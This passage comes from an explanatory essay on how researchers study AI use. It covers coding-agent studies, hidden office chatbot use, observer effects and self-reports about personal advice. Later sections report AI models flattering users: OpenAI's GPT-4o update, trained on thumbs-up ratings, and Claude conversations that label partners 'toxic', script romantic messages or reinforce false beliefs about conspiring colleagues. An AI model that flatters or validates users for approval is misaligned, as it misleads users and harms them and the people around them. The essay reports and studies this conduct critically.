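Eight of the ten developers ranked in the same half, higher or lower, for both test results and understanding. Of the other two, one passed 112 tests but scored zero for understanding, and said, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." The other passed only 31 tests but scored 10 points for understanding.

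The first developer asked the agent to verify its work in nearly 30 percent of prompts, but the recordings showed that the developer rarely reviewed the output personally. An analyst who saw only the prompts might have thought the developer was careful. Across the group, developers with lower understanding scores asked the agent for checks more often, in 21.9 percent of prompts compared with 15.2 percent for the others. Developers in the two profiles that asked most often also spent the least time running tests themselves from the command line.

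The recordings could also have misled anyone who judged understanding by how long people looked at code. Four developers did well on both the tests and the explanations, yet on average they had the code open for only 1.5 percent of the session. They spent about a quarter of the session watching the agent work, and often checked the running application.

Asking the developers produced the most revealing evidence in this case. The question worked better than METR's exit question because it was about something they had just made, and the graders could check each answer against the code. A general survey question such as "Do you understand the code you submit?" would have been much easier to answer favourably.

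Whether the first developer relied on the agent too much depends on what happens to the code. Passing the tests may be enough for a prototype that will be thrown away. If the same developer has to fix the application a month later, not understanding it could make the work harder. The study didn't follow any of the developers for that long.

It was also a laboratory study with set tasks and a time limit, and Qiao and colleagues do not claim that the patterns hold beyond these ten people. The cutoff for test performance separated developers with similar results, since one counted as a high performer with 67 tests and another as a low performer with 65. The scores measured the explanations people gave, so a developer who was tired or inarticulate after two hours may have understood more than their score indicates.

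### Whether watching was what made the difference

METR's main advantage in measuring speed was that it timed each task and assigned AI at random. A researcher who had instead sat beside each of the 16 developers for a month, without random assignment, would have seen them write prompts, wait and throw away bad code, but would not have known how long the same tasks would have taken without AI. The researcher might well have shared the developers' impression that AI was helping.

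The experiment could have found the slowdown without recordings, because the main estimate relied on the times that developers reported. The recordings made that estimate more credible and showed how developers spent the extra time. To test whether watching would have corrected the mistake, METR could show the recordings to programmers who don't know the results and ask them how much time AI had saved. If they also guessed about 20 percent, observation without a comparison would have been no better than the exit survey.

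Studying how people work, by contrast, requires observing or questioning them closely. Random assignment wouldn't have shown Huang and colleagues which developers read the code, and timing the golf tasks wouldn't have shown who understood the result. However, neither study can show whether the participants' habits made them faster.

Experiments also depend on developers agreeing to work without AI, and METR found that some refused. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's use of such tools, describes a group of studies that avoid this problem by using records of real work. They find increases in completed code changes ranging from a few percent to over 60 percent. But these studies measure output, and the increases may partly reflect smaller changes or different work.

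METR's later experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), let everyone use AI. It randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active work to make the same program run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. With this design, participants can't hold back the jobs they most want AI for. However, it compares two models on one set task, so it can't show how much time either would save a developer on an ordinary day's work.

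## Office workers who may hide their use of AI

The developers who shared their screens with researchers had volunteered to show how they worked with AI, but many office workers would rather not show anyone. Their employer may not have approved the tool, or they may worry that colleagues will think them lazy or incompetent for using it. They can leave the chatbot closed while a researcher is watching.

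Gabriel Alcaras and Donato Ricci, researchers at the Paris university Sciences Po, designed the study behind *Configuration Work* with this problem in mind. They asked workers to bring their AI conversations to a series of meetings away from the office, rather than watching people at their desks.

### Why they stayed away from the office

Chatbot use is hard to observe, partly because chatbots answer each user separately, on that person's own screen, and the companies that run them let outsiders see very little. The software also changes so often that a description based on one visit can soon be out of date.

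Another difficulty was that workers had often started using AI on their own, without telling their managers, a practice organisations call "shadow AI". Several participants said they censored themselves at work, playing down their use and keeping quiet about its most questionable parts. In the conference abstract *Studying LLMs-in-use*, Alcaras and Ricci argue that workers feel pressure to describe how they should use AI instead of how they actually use it.

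These are good reasons to expect an observer to miss some use of AI. But *Configuration Work* reports no attempt to watch the same people at their desks, so it can't show how much an observer would have missed.

### Seven months of meetings

Alcaras and Ricci call their setting a "studio". They planned four cohorts of eight people, each meeting regularly for several months. Two cohorts consisted of master's students with some professional work, one of mid-career artists and cultural producers, and one of mid-career civil servants. The published findings come from the first student cohort, which ran from September 2024 to March 2025, with supporting material from the next two.

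The eight students in that cohort had worked in junior roles such as legal intern and research assistant. The researchers paid them to take part and gave them professional accounts with ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral. After an individual interview, each student worked through a 120-page workbook between meetings. They annotated old conversations, gave the same prompt to different models, and drew diagrams of how they had pursued a particular goal with AI. Then they discussed the results as a group.

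This produced 30 hours of recorded meetings, eight hours of interviews, 400 pages of written notes and more than 600 AI conversations. The researchers could use these records to check some of what people told them. For example, participants said they rarely took much care over prompts, and their conversations were indeed full of typos and awkward phrasing. At the end, participants read drafts of the findings and could challenge the interpretation.

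### Four changes in the work

The participants had to split their work into pieces. Alice, a legal intern, had thought of one of her tasks as a single job until ChatGPT tried to do it all at once and gave a confused answer. She learned to give it one step at a time. Constance, an economics research assistant, got less relevant answers when she put too much background into a prompt, so she began opening a new chat for each narrow question. In factories, managers and engineers usually divide the work into small steps, but these office workers each had to do it alone.

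AI also added work to the day, because people had to write prompts and check answers. The researchers had expected at least a few participants to enjoy working on their prompts to get better answers, but nobody did. "I just want the machine to do it," said Guillaume, who was known in the group for inventive experiments. ChatGPT wrote quickly but gave people more to read, and its mistakes were harder to spot when it sounded like a lawyer or an economist. Tobias liked to add "this is very important for my work" to his prompts. He couldn't tell whether it improved the answers, but it made him feel he had tried hard enough.

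Some participants coped by giving AI tasks they could judge quickly, including tasks outside their expertise, where they knew or cared less about the details. Several counted coding among these tasks because a program either runs or doesn't. This could lead to over-reliance, since a program can run and still give the wrong result. The developers in the Zoom study also read less of the AI's code when the subject was unfamiliar.

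Over the months, the participants stopped addressing ChatGPT as a fellow expert and began explaining things as they would to a newcomer. Camille, another legal intern, compared it to an intern who never learns, because it needed constant reminders, while a human intern would soon revise every email without being told. Others agreed that having to remind it bothered them more than its mistakes did.

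Participants also found uses for a tool outside their social circle. Charlotte felt nervous before phone calls, especially in English, her second language, so she asked ChatGPT for a short script. She rarely looked at it during the call but felt calmer having it. She called such requests "silly work". The researchers had already seen similar requests in other participants' private notes.

Lastly, work became less satisfying. Constance came to rely on AI for all her coding and liked getting the results, but she felt like "just an interface for code that's already been written". When she was learning to program without AI, each success had felt like an event. Guillaume said that some tasks he had never found boring became boring once he gave them to AI.

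### What the participants needed

User ratings would have missed much of this. Constance could sincerely have given a thumbs-up to every program that ran. Charlotte needed reassurance in private, but an analyst reading her log would see a request for a phone script and might conclude that she needed better scripts. She would probably stop asking for reassurance if her manager could read the conversation.

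Some product requirements follow fairly directly from the changes Alcaras and Ricci describe, though they don't spell them out. Alice needed an assistant that could finish a long task without losing track of it. People who were tired of checking answers needed shorter ones with the doubtful parts marked. Camille needed an assistant that would keep applying corrections. AI systems have become much better at long tasks since early 2025, so splitting work up may be less of a burden now. But the loss of satisfaction could get worse, because a better coding assistant would leave Constance with even less to do herself.

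A patient interviewer could have learned most of this, since the participants described it themselves. The main advantages of the studio were the conversations on the table and the time it allowed. In the final session, participants could look back over half a year and describe how their work had changed. But the researchers never saw them at work, so they don't know whether anyone sent a summary without reading it, or what colleagues thought of the summaries.

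Participants could also withhold embarrassing conversations, and people determined to hide their AI use are unlikely to apply for a study in which they would discuss it for months. The sample was also narrow, with eight students at an elite university, and Alcaras and Ricci don't claim that every worker will have the same experiences.

### Fourteen hours at a German manufacturer

For *Enacting Large Language Models at Work*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Klenk (2026) shadowed seven employees in sales, marketing, engineering and other departments at a small electronics manufacturer in Germany. Klenk watched each of them for about an hour in June 2025 and again roughly six weeks later, then interviewed them.

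Visiting the same people twice showed how their habits changed. During the first visit, one employee who prepared monthly sales reports tried to analyse the data with Microsoft's Copilot in Excel and had a lot of trouble. By the second visit, the employee was analysing the data by hand and using AI for other steps, including writing a short explanation of the figures. A survey that asked only how often the employee used AI might have recorded no change.

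In interviews, employees said they kept sensitive information out of their prompts, and during the visits Klenk mostly saw them do so. But once, somebody typed in a customer's name, which was a small breach of data protection. This would probably not have shown up in a questionnaire on data protection, because the person may not have noticed it or may have thought it too minor to mention.

Nearly all of the seven office workers Klenk watched checked the AI's answers carefully. One marketing employee read a draft line by line, deleted the emojis and added the company's own terms. It's hard to know whether this was normal. An engineering employee told Klenk about colleagues who had passed on unchecked text that clearly came from ChatGPT, and another said some colleagues thought of AI as a "secret weapon". Perhaps the seven were more careful than their colleagues, since Klenk had chosen regular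 users who agreed to be shadowed. They may also have been more careful because someone was watching, or more willing to talk about other people's carelessness than their own.

Klenk acknowledges that being watched may have changed people's behaviour, and suggests that the second visit reduced the risk. But two one-hour visits aren't much time to get used to an observer, and the employees knew in advance which task they would do. The company also had AI guidelines and gave staff access to Copilot and ChatGPT, so the seven employees had less to hide than someone using a forbidden tool.

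Some consequences came out only in the interviews. In sales, temporary staff and trainees used to look up potential customers' addresses, but one person could now do this with AI. Klenk points out that junior staff may therefore lose chances to learn from colleagues. An observer watching the salesperson would have seen a quick, successful search but could not have known who used to do it.

### Chat histories at an Italian software firm

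Calefato, Pajonk and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Adoption to Sustained Use*, had also planned to sit beside people as they worked. They were studying Apuliasoft, a software company in Bari with about 45 employees, where staff could choose to work remotely, which made it difficult to spend whole days with them. Instead, in late 2024, the team held 11 scheduled sessions in which developers went through their chat histories with a researcher. The team also talked informally with staff and managers.

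The sessions showed how people's prompts had developed and how they fitted AI into their work. A developer could explain an odd request on the spot, an advantage over reading the log alone. But the conversations had already happened, and the developer could choose which ones to open.

The fieldwork also found that people used AI alone and not in team meetings. In the survey, 88 percent of the 17 respondents likewise said they never used it in stand-ups, the short meetings where a team reviews its progress, but 53 percent said AI had improved collaboration. Both can be true, because someone may ask ChatGPT about a subject before discussing it. An observer who attended only the meetings would miss this use.

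Apuliasoft is a poor test of whether people hide their use of AI, because managers neither required nor discouraged it and all 27 developers who answered the first survey said they had tried it. The researchers also found much more enthusiasm than Alcaras and Ricci did. In a later survey of 154 developers at small and medium-sized Italian companies, those who enjoyed AI more were more likely to intend to keep using it. The difference in enthusiasm may come from the kind of work or from the people who took part, so the Paris students' dislike of prompting may not be typical.

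### An Atlassian employee studies colleagues

Rheams's *Ethnographic Perspectives on AI Chatbots in Customer Support* describes a study at Atlassian, the software company where Rheams works. Between March and August 2023, 30 support engineers tried a prototype assistant that summarised technical documents and drafted replies to customers. They rated each answer's accuracy with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Rheams and a colleague also shadowed and interviewed engineers over Zoom, recording about 17 hours.

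The team compared the assistant's drafts with the replies engineers sent in 100 completed support tickets. Less than 20 percent of the text in those replies came from the AI. Usually no more than a few phrases or bullet points survived, even when the engineer had marked the answer correct and helpful. Engineers took pride in their replies and wanted customers to hear their own voice. The ratings may have been accurate about the answers, but they didn't show how little of the text engineers would use.

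Comparing texts was enough to find this, but watching people helped explain what else they valued. An engineer from Brazil used AI to check whether a Portuguese pun would still work in English, because he wanted some of his personality to come through in his reply. Accuracy ratings would not have captured that use. In over 80 percent of the interviews and shadowing sessions, engineers also talked about feeling more confident. This suggests that engineers need help with tone and language, even when they discard the draft.

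The obstacle at Atlassian was engineers' fear of losing their jobs. The technology industry had been laying people off, and Rheams was advising senior leaders while asking engineers about a tool that might replace some of them. The team kept the recordings from participants' managers, got managers to agree that refusing to take part would not count against anyone, and let engineers leave the study without giving a reason. Rheams also began interviews by admitting to being an insider who might influence the answers. According to Rheams, this opened up conversations that led to some of the study's most surprising findings, but there is no way to know what the engineers still left out.

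The office workers could hardly hide their use of the prototype, because the company logged almost every click, but they could have used another chatbot without the team knowing. The option to leave may also have skewed the group towards people who liked AI, which Rheams acknowledges.

### How much being watched changes behaviour

Researchers often call the observer effect the Hawthorne effect, after studies of workers at a Western Electric factory near Chicago in the 1920s and 1930s. Most attempts to measure it come from health research. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) covered 19 studies designed to measure it, eight of them randomised trials. Most found that taking part in research had some effect, but the studies varied so much, and were so open to bias, that the reviewers could not say how large the effect was or when to expect it.

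The effect of being watched varies widely even for a single behaviour. Purssell, Drey and colleagues reviewed nine studies of health workers who knew someone was checking whether they cleaned their hands (*The Hawthorne effect on adherence to hand hygiene in patient care*). Estimates of the effect on hand cleaning ranged from a 6.9 percent decrease to a 65.3 percent increase.

*Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* combines 15 studies and gives an odds ratio of 1.41, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.13 to 1.75. If half of people would normally do something, an odds ratio of 1.41 means that about 59 percent would do it when being studied. The effect was much smaller in the more reliable studies, where the interval was 0.99 to 1.09, or anything from no effect to a rise from 50 to about 52 percent. The large effects came from observational studies and those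 with weaker evidence.

None of these figures can be used to correct a study of AI in an office. Hand cleaning is a reasonable comparison for checking an AI's answer, since people know they are supposed to do both and both take little time. But many office workers can easily go an hour without a chatbot, while a nurse can't work that long without touching anything. Office workers may also have more to lose if they are using a chatbot against company rules.

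A company could measure part of the effect by comparing how often people used its approved AI tool on days with and without an observer. If use fell on observed days, the visits would understate normal use. The comparison would not detect people switching from a personal account to the approved tool while observed, which could make use appear to rise.

### Hidden use in surveys

People can also hide their AI use from a questionnaire, but many will tell researchers, who have no power over them, that they have hidden it from someone else. *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024) reports that 112 of 180 AI chatbot users surveyed, or 62 percent, said they had used one secretly. That figure isn't a rate for offices, because the question asked whether they had ever done so and wasn't limited to work.

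Interviews can reveal why office workers hide their use of AI. Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, interviewed 19 people in fields such as law, data science and human resources. Some saw removing the telltale signs of AI from a document as proof of their own expertise, so shame was not the only motive. Because people remove these signs, finished documents are poor evidence of AI use. Someone comparing the Atlassian replies with ordinary ones might have concluded that the engineers barely used the assistant, when they had used it to prepare their own version. Xia and colleagues recruited participants through an online platform instead of through employers, which probably made participants more willing to talk. But the study excluded anyone whose organisation explicitly banned AI, and those workers may have the strongest reasons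 to hide their use.

It is much harder to measure how much workers under-report their use of AI. The University of Chicago survey can't settle the question for offices because it surveyed students. An experiment could randomly assign office workers to answer a questionnaire either anonymously or under their own names. The difference in reported use would show how much more people hide when they can be identified, but not how much they hide even when anonymous.

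Researchers can also ask about AI use indirectly. *Academics and Generative AI* (2025) asked 214 university teachers ten questions, most of them indirect to reduce the pressure to give a respectable answer. They covered, for example, teachers' confidence in detecting AI and their willingness to share prompts. But only people who said they had used generative AI for work could take part, which excluded anyone unwilling to admit it.

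A list experiment would protect individuals better. Researchers show half the respondents four harmless statements and ask only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus "I have used AI at work without telling my manager". Suppose the first group averages 1.8 true statements and the second 2.2. The difference of 0.4 suggests that 40 percent have used AI secretly, yet nobody has had to admit it. Researchers need a large sample for a precise estimate, and they can't learn from this method what those people used AI for.

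Official statistics can make workers' reports of AI use look more complete than they are. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compares European workers' reports of using AI with the share of companies that use it. Across 303 combinations of industry and country, the correlation was 0.86, so workers' answers are a good guide to where AI is more common. The total may still be too low, because the correlation would be just as high if only half the users in every industry admitted to using AI. Companies may also be unaware of the same unapproved use that their workers leave out.

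### Which remedies might help

Longer observation helps most when avoiding AI makes the work harder. An employee can do without a chatbot for an hour but may open it when a deadline approaches on the third day. Rheams found it valuable to spend extra time in team meetings and informal conversations. Even then, an employee who could be disciplined for using AI can wait until the observer leaves or use it on a phone.

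Studying office workers outside the workplace removes them from managers and colleagues who might disapprove of their AI use. In the studio, away from work, participants admitted to hasty prompts, laziness and needing a script for a phone call, though they might have told a trusted researcher at work the same things. But outside the workplace, the researcher hears about the work instead of seeing it.

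Outside researchers have less power over the people they study, but they may struggle to get access. Klenk already had a professional connection with the German firm, and one of the researchers at Apuliasoft had been an intern there. An insider like Rheams also knows the job well enough to understand what people are doing. Even when a study is independent of the employer, others may have an interest in the results. Google's charitable arm supported the Sciences Po project, although the findings are unflattering to AI products.

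Logs are the best check on how often people use an approved tool. *Generative AI Uses and Risks for Knowledge Workers in a Science Organization* (2025) combined a survey and interviews at a US national laboratory with records from Argo, the lab's own AI system. The records included each user's name, the time, the model and the length of the messages, but not their text. They could show that someone who reported weekly use actually used Argo every day, but not what that person used it for or whether they also used ChatGPT on a phone. Storing the text would reveal more, but it would raise confidentiality problems and might lead people to move their most sensitive uses to personal accounts.

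### Whether concealment harms observation more

When workers hide their use of AI, observation probably underestimates the number of users more than surveys do. A survey can be anonymous, but an observer knows whose screen they are watching. Workers who want to hide their use can refuse to take part or avoid opening the chatbot while they are watched, and the observer may not be able to tell. Surveys also miss some of these workers, but at least some who hide AI from their managers will report using it if their answers can't be traced to them.

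Observation works better than a survey for people who are willing to use AI in front of a researcher. They can decide to check an answer more carefully than usual, but it's harder to control everything they type, as the customer's name in Germany showed. A survey depends on people noticing such details, remembering them and being willing to report them.

An employer who wants to know about hidden use should therefore start with an anonymous survey run by outside researchers. The survey could end by inviting workers to contact the researchers separately and go through some of their real conversations with AI, away from the office. Those who accept will still be the more open ones, but the survey would give some idea of how many others hide their use.

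## Personal advice from chatbots: what users report, rate highly and do

People can misjudge how they use chatbots for personal advice, even when they are willing to talk about it. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked 52 people how they used ChatGPT or Claude for personal questions, then compared the answers with 140,834 messages from their chat histories.

### Asking for a verdict

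The researchers wanted to know how often people treat a chatbot as an "oracle", an authority that can settle a personal matter for them. Someone who types "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" is asking for a verdict. A person taking the non-oracle approach would ask what makes such criticism fair or unfair, then decide for themselves. The study pairs the two approaches for each of four tasks.

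| Task | Oracle request | Non-oracle counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Tell me whether this text means she is upset | Suggest several ways to read the text |
| Judging right and wrong | Tell me whether my manager was unfair | Explain what would make the criticism fair or unfair |
| Choosing what to do | Plan my evening | Suggest some ways I could spend the evening |
| Writing to someone | Write a message saying I can't come | Make my own draft warmer |

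An oracle request isn't necessarily harmful. Letting a chatbot plan an evening, for example, does little harm. Cheng and colleagues don't try to say which questions people should answer themselves.

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, assigned each message to one of the eight roles or to a ninth category for everything else, such as factual questions and creative writing. To check it, two expert annotators labelled 219 messages from the study's datasets. They agreed with the model a little over 70 percent of the time. With nine equally common labels, chance alone would produce about 11 percent. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

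κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 70 percent observed agreement and 11 percent expected by chance, κ is about 0.66. The annotators' agreement with each other was similar, at 0.67, probably because many messages fit more than one role. Any single label is doubtful, so a ranking based on an average of 2,700 messages per person should be more reliable, unless the errors tend to go in the same direction. The annotators couldn't check the donated messages because participants shared only the labels.

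Cheng and colleagues recruited participants on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Of the 932 people who started the screening survey, 139 qualified because they regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters and had had more than 50 conversations with a chatbot, but only 52 of them finished the study. Participants had to request their data and return a day or more later to upload it, so some of the other 87 may have lost interest, and others may have had conversations they didn't want any software to process.

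### Twelve out of 52

Before uploading anything, participants listed the roles they used and ranked them by frequency. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named the one they used most. Guessing at random among the eight roles would have produced six or seven correct answers, so participants had only a slight idea of their habits.

Participants mostly erred in the same direction, overstating their use of non-oracle roles and understating their use of oracle roles. When they put a non-oracle role in their top three, it was actually in their bottom three 40 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for oracle roles. When an oracle role was actually in their top three, they had ranked it in the bottom three or left it out 48 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for non-oracle roles. Across the group, asking the chatbot to make a decision was the most common role in the messages but came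 fourth in the self-reports. Asking it to lay out the considerations behind a judgement came second in the self-reports and second to last in the messages.

Social desirability bias might explain such a lopsided result more easily than ordinary forgetting, since it sounds better to work things out than to be told what to do. The researchers tried to limit this bias by asking only about the benefits of AI and never mentioning possible harms.

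Another explanation is that participants described their purpose, while the classifier labeled messages by their wording. Someone who types "Should I take this job?" may want a firm opinion to argue with rather than follow. They could truthfully say that the chatbot helps them think, but their message would still count as an oracle request. The messages alone can't show how many participants used the chatbot this way.

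Each participant then saw charts of their own use, with examples from their messages. All but one accepted the analysis as accurate, and 35 expressed surprise. One person "felt a little gross" about asking the AI what to do more often than asking it for help working that out. Another tended to leave decisions to the AI when under stress and resume making them when life returned to normal. Asked how much they used AI overall, 25 said about the right amount, 23 said more than they would like, and 4 said less.

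When participants described one change they would make, 19 said they would rely on AI less as an oracle, seven wanted to use AI more, and six planned no change. Nobody checked what they did afterwards. Participants' acceptance of the charts is weak evidence that the labels were right, because people who had just misjudged their own habits could hardly check thousands of labels from memory.

The share of oracle requests in the donated messages rose between December 2022 and August 2026. Cheng and colleagues point out that the rise could reflect changes in the models or in who was using them, as well as changes in people's habits.

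### People who call ChatGPT a friend

Self-reports proved more reliable in an earlier study that asked an easier question. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, surveyed users of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode in November 2024 and received 4,076 responses. The team also ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million conversations, which no person read, to look for signs such as affection or requests for emotional support.

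The researchers could compare both kinds of evidence for about 400 people. On average, those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend did express more affection towards it and seek more support from it. This is a less demanding test than ranking eight roles, and it doesn't show whether any of them knew how often they did these things.

Emotional use, as measured by the classifiers, was also concentrated in a few people. Among roughly 6,000 heavy users, most showed any given sign of it in few or none of their conversations, often fewer than 1 percent. The signs were common in the top tenth of users, and for a handful of people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. These people would not be visible in an average survey score, and a researcher observing a dozen volunteers would probably not meet any of them.

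The logs couldn't show whether people were lonely, so the team also ran a 28-day trial, which 981 people completed. By the end, participants were less lonely on average but socialised less. Those who spent the most time with ChatGPT reported more loneliness and less contact with others. The researchers hadn't assigned how long each person used it, so longer use may have contributed to this, or lonelier people may have used ChatGPT more. They also had no comparison group without a chatbot, and they acknowledge that the well-being measures were self-reports.

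### How OpenAI came to release a flatterer

Ratings avoid some of the problems of surveys because users don't have to remember anything to click a thumbs-up. But ratings measure a momentary reaction, and OpenAI relied on that reaction both to train the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 and to decide whether to release it.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI combines signals for several qualities, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For the April update, it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to these signals.

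Suppose, as an invented example, that a blunt answer scores 8 on the main training signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80 percent of the total, the blunt answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.5 to 6.5, and the model learns to flatter even though users' tastes haven't changed.

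OpenAI's explanation was similar. It believed that its changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It only partly blamed the thumbs ratings, because the same update had changed other things, including how the model used memory, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a simpler diagnosis. This New York Times investigation, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that OpenAI's teams found the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

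OpenAI tried several candidate versions on small groups of users. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. HH also did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, but none of the tests OpenAI used before a release tracked sycophancy. The user trial couldn't make up for this because it relied partly on thumbs-up clicks, which OpenAI had been training the model to get.

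The doubts came from people whose job was to talk to the model and judge how it behaved, in what OpenAI called "vibe checks". Accounts differ on how clear their warning was. OpenAI says that its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the favourable figures over a few people's doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

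The release reached all users on Friday, 25 April. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. People immediately complained that it was praising them too much. One user proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" to mock it and got a reply that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, then took about another day to restore an earlier version.

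The complaints came from the most outspoken users, not a random sample, which helps explain why people in the trial liked a model that others were ridiculing within two days. The two groups were also probably judging it differently. People in the trial were mostly rating answers to their own questions, while people on social media could see ChatGPT praising somebody else's idea, or a deliberately terrible one, which makes flattery easier to recognise.

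### What changed at OpenAI

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before general release, and add tests for sycophancy. Such tests were feasible, because its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

The rollback was only a partial fix. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored March version was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it because it was better than earlier versions at mathematics, science and coding. GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less validating, and outside experts judged it safer. But some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend.

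In October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. The accompanying goals included raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. If people come back for the flattery, daily use will make a flattering model look better, just as thumbs-up ratings can. Hands-on testers might spot the problem again, but that would help only if managers put the testers' judgment ahead of growth in users.

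### Thumbs-up for conversations that Anthropic flagged

The GPT-4o episode concerned one faulty update. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a wider pattern in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They studied what they call disempowerment, in which talking to an AI leads people to hold false beliefs, make judgements that don't reflect their own values, or act against those values.

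Conversation logs rarely show what users believed or did afterwards, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for harm. In one group of conversations, Claude heard one partner's account of a relationship and called the other partner "toxic" or "manipulative". In another, it wrote complete romantic messages for users and told them how many hours to wait before replying, and they came back for the next instruction.

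Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that they occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (around 8 percent) than in those about software (below 1 percent).

These figures depend on another Claude model, which rated each conversation on a four-level scale from none to severe. More than 95 percent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, a loose standard that counts "mild" and "moderate" as a match.

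Sharma and colleagues studied user ratings in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that people had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This was true across subjects, so more generous ratings for conversations about relationships don't fully explain it.

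The pattern changed when users seemed to have acted on what Claude wrote. Some had sent messages it wrote to partners or relatives, then returned to the conversation saying "I regretted it instantly" or "it wasn't me". Conversations showing this kind of harm were rated thumbs-up far less often than average. But the method partly explains the drop, because the researchers used regret as one of the main signs of harm. If someone clicked thumbs-up, sent a damaging message and never came back, the conversation would still count as a success.

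By contrast, users who adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them continued to give above-average ratings. Some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most said they still held the beliefs and expressed no regret. A user who still believes a chatbot's claim that colleagues are plotting against them is likely to be grateful for the warning.

The people who click these buttons may not be typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. Some may also have received good advice and been right to like it, since potentially harmful conversations don't always cause harm. Still, the ratings show that a developer can't count on users to give such conversations low ratings.

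User ratings also don't necessarily determine how a model behaves. Developers often train models with a preference model, a program trained on human choices to predict which answers people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues gave Claude 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers and used one of Anthropic's preference models to choose among its replies. This neither raised nor lowered the share of disempowering answers by much. The preference model therefore favoured such answers less than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did.

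### Why approval can rise with harm

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) found that flattery can please people and harm them at the same time. In a three-week study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, they randomly assigned 1,364 people to discuss personal matters every other day with an AI that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral or one that challenged them, or to use no AI.

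People who used the sycophantic AI found their conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the advice than the neutral group. They spent about as much time with other people, but were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social contact (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Anyone choosing between the two systems by user rating would have picked the one that left people slightly less satisfied with their social contact.

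In another experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic AI. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. In a third experiment, people rated the sycophantic AI higher than the neutral one for emotional support, recognising their strengths and making them feel certain, but no higher for practical advice or new perspectives.

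Suppose someone describes a quarrel with their sister and asks a chatbot who was right. The chatbot has heard only one side, but it agrees with the user, who feels relieved and clicks thumbs-up. A week later the user still hasn't apologised. The chatbot's agreement prolonged the quarrel, but the user rated it before that effect was visible. Much of the harm falls on the sister, who can't rate the advice. The patients whose clinicians rated an AI's advice were in a similar position.

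Users' ratings can depend on the question they are asked. Cheng and colleagues retrained some models to give fewer verdicts and showed 200 people their answers alongside those of the original models. People favoured the original models' answers when asked for their immediate preference, but the retrained models' answers when asked which would help them develop their own interpretation. Developers could easily add the second question to a rating box, but it wouldn't help with harms users can't notice, such as a false belief about the sister.

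### After the answer

Neither OpenAI's user trial nor Anthropic's study used field observers, and most evidence about what people do with personal advice comes from asking them. *Tailored to you* (2026), a paper on personalised chatbots, cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following AI advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. Such reports can cover very different actions. Someone who says they followed a chatbot's advice to be firmer with a colleague may have had a calm talk or sent a furious email.

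Someone shadowing that person could see which it was. An observer could see whether a user sends the chatbot's message unchanged, softens it, waits until morning or deletes it. The chat log may end at the draft. Observers could also help explain Cheng and colleagues' mismatch by watching whether people who ask for a verdict follow it or argue with it.

An observer might also find out whom the user didn't ask. In one of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 592 people named someone they would normally turn to, then discussed their problem with an AI. Those who got the sycophantic version felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough. If they never call the person they named, the chat log won't show it, and an observer could miss it too. The researcher would have to ask for the person's name at the start, as Ibrahim and colleagues did, and check later whether the two had spoken.

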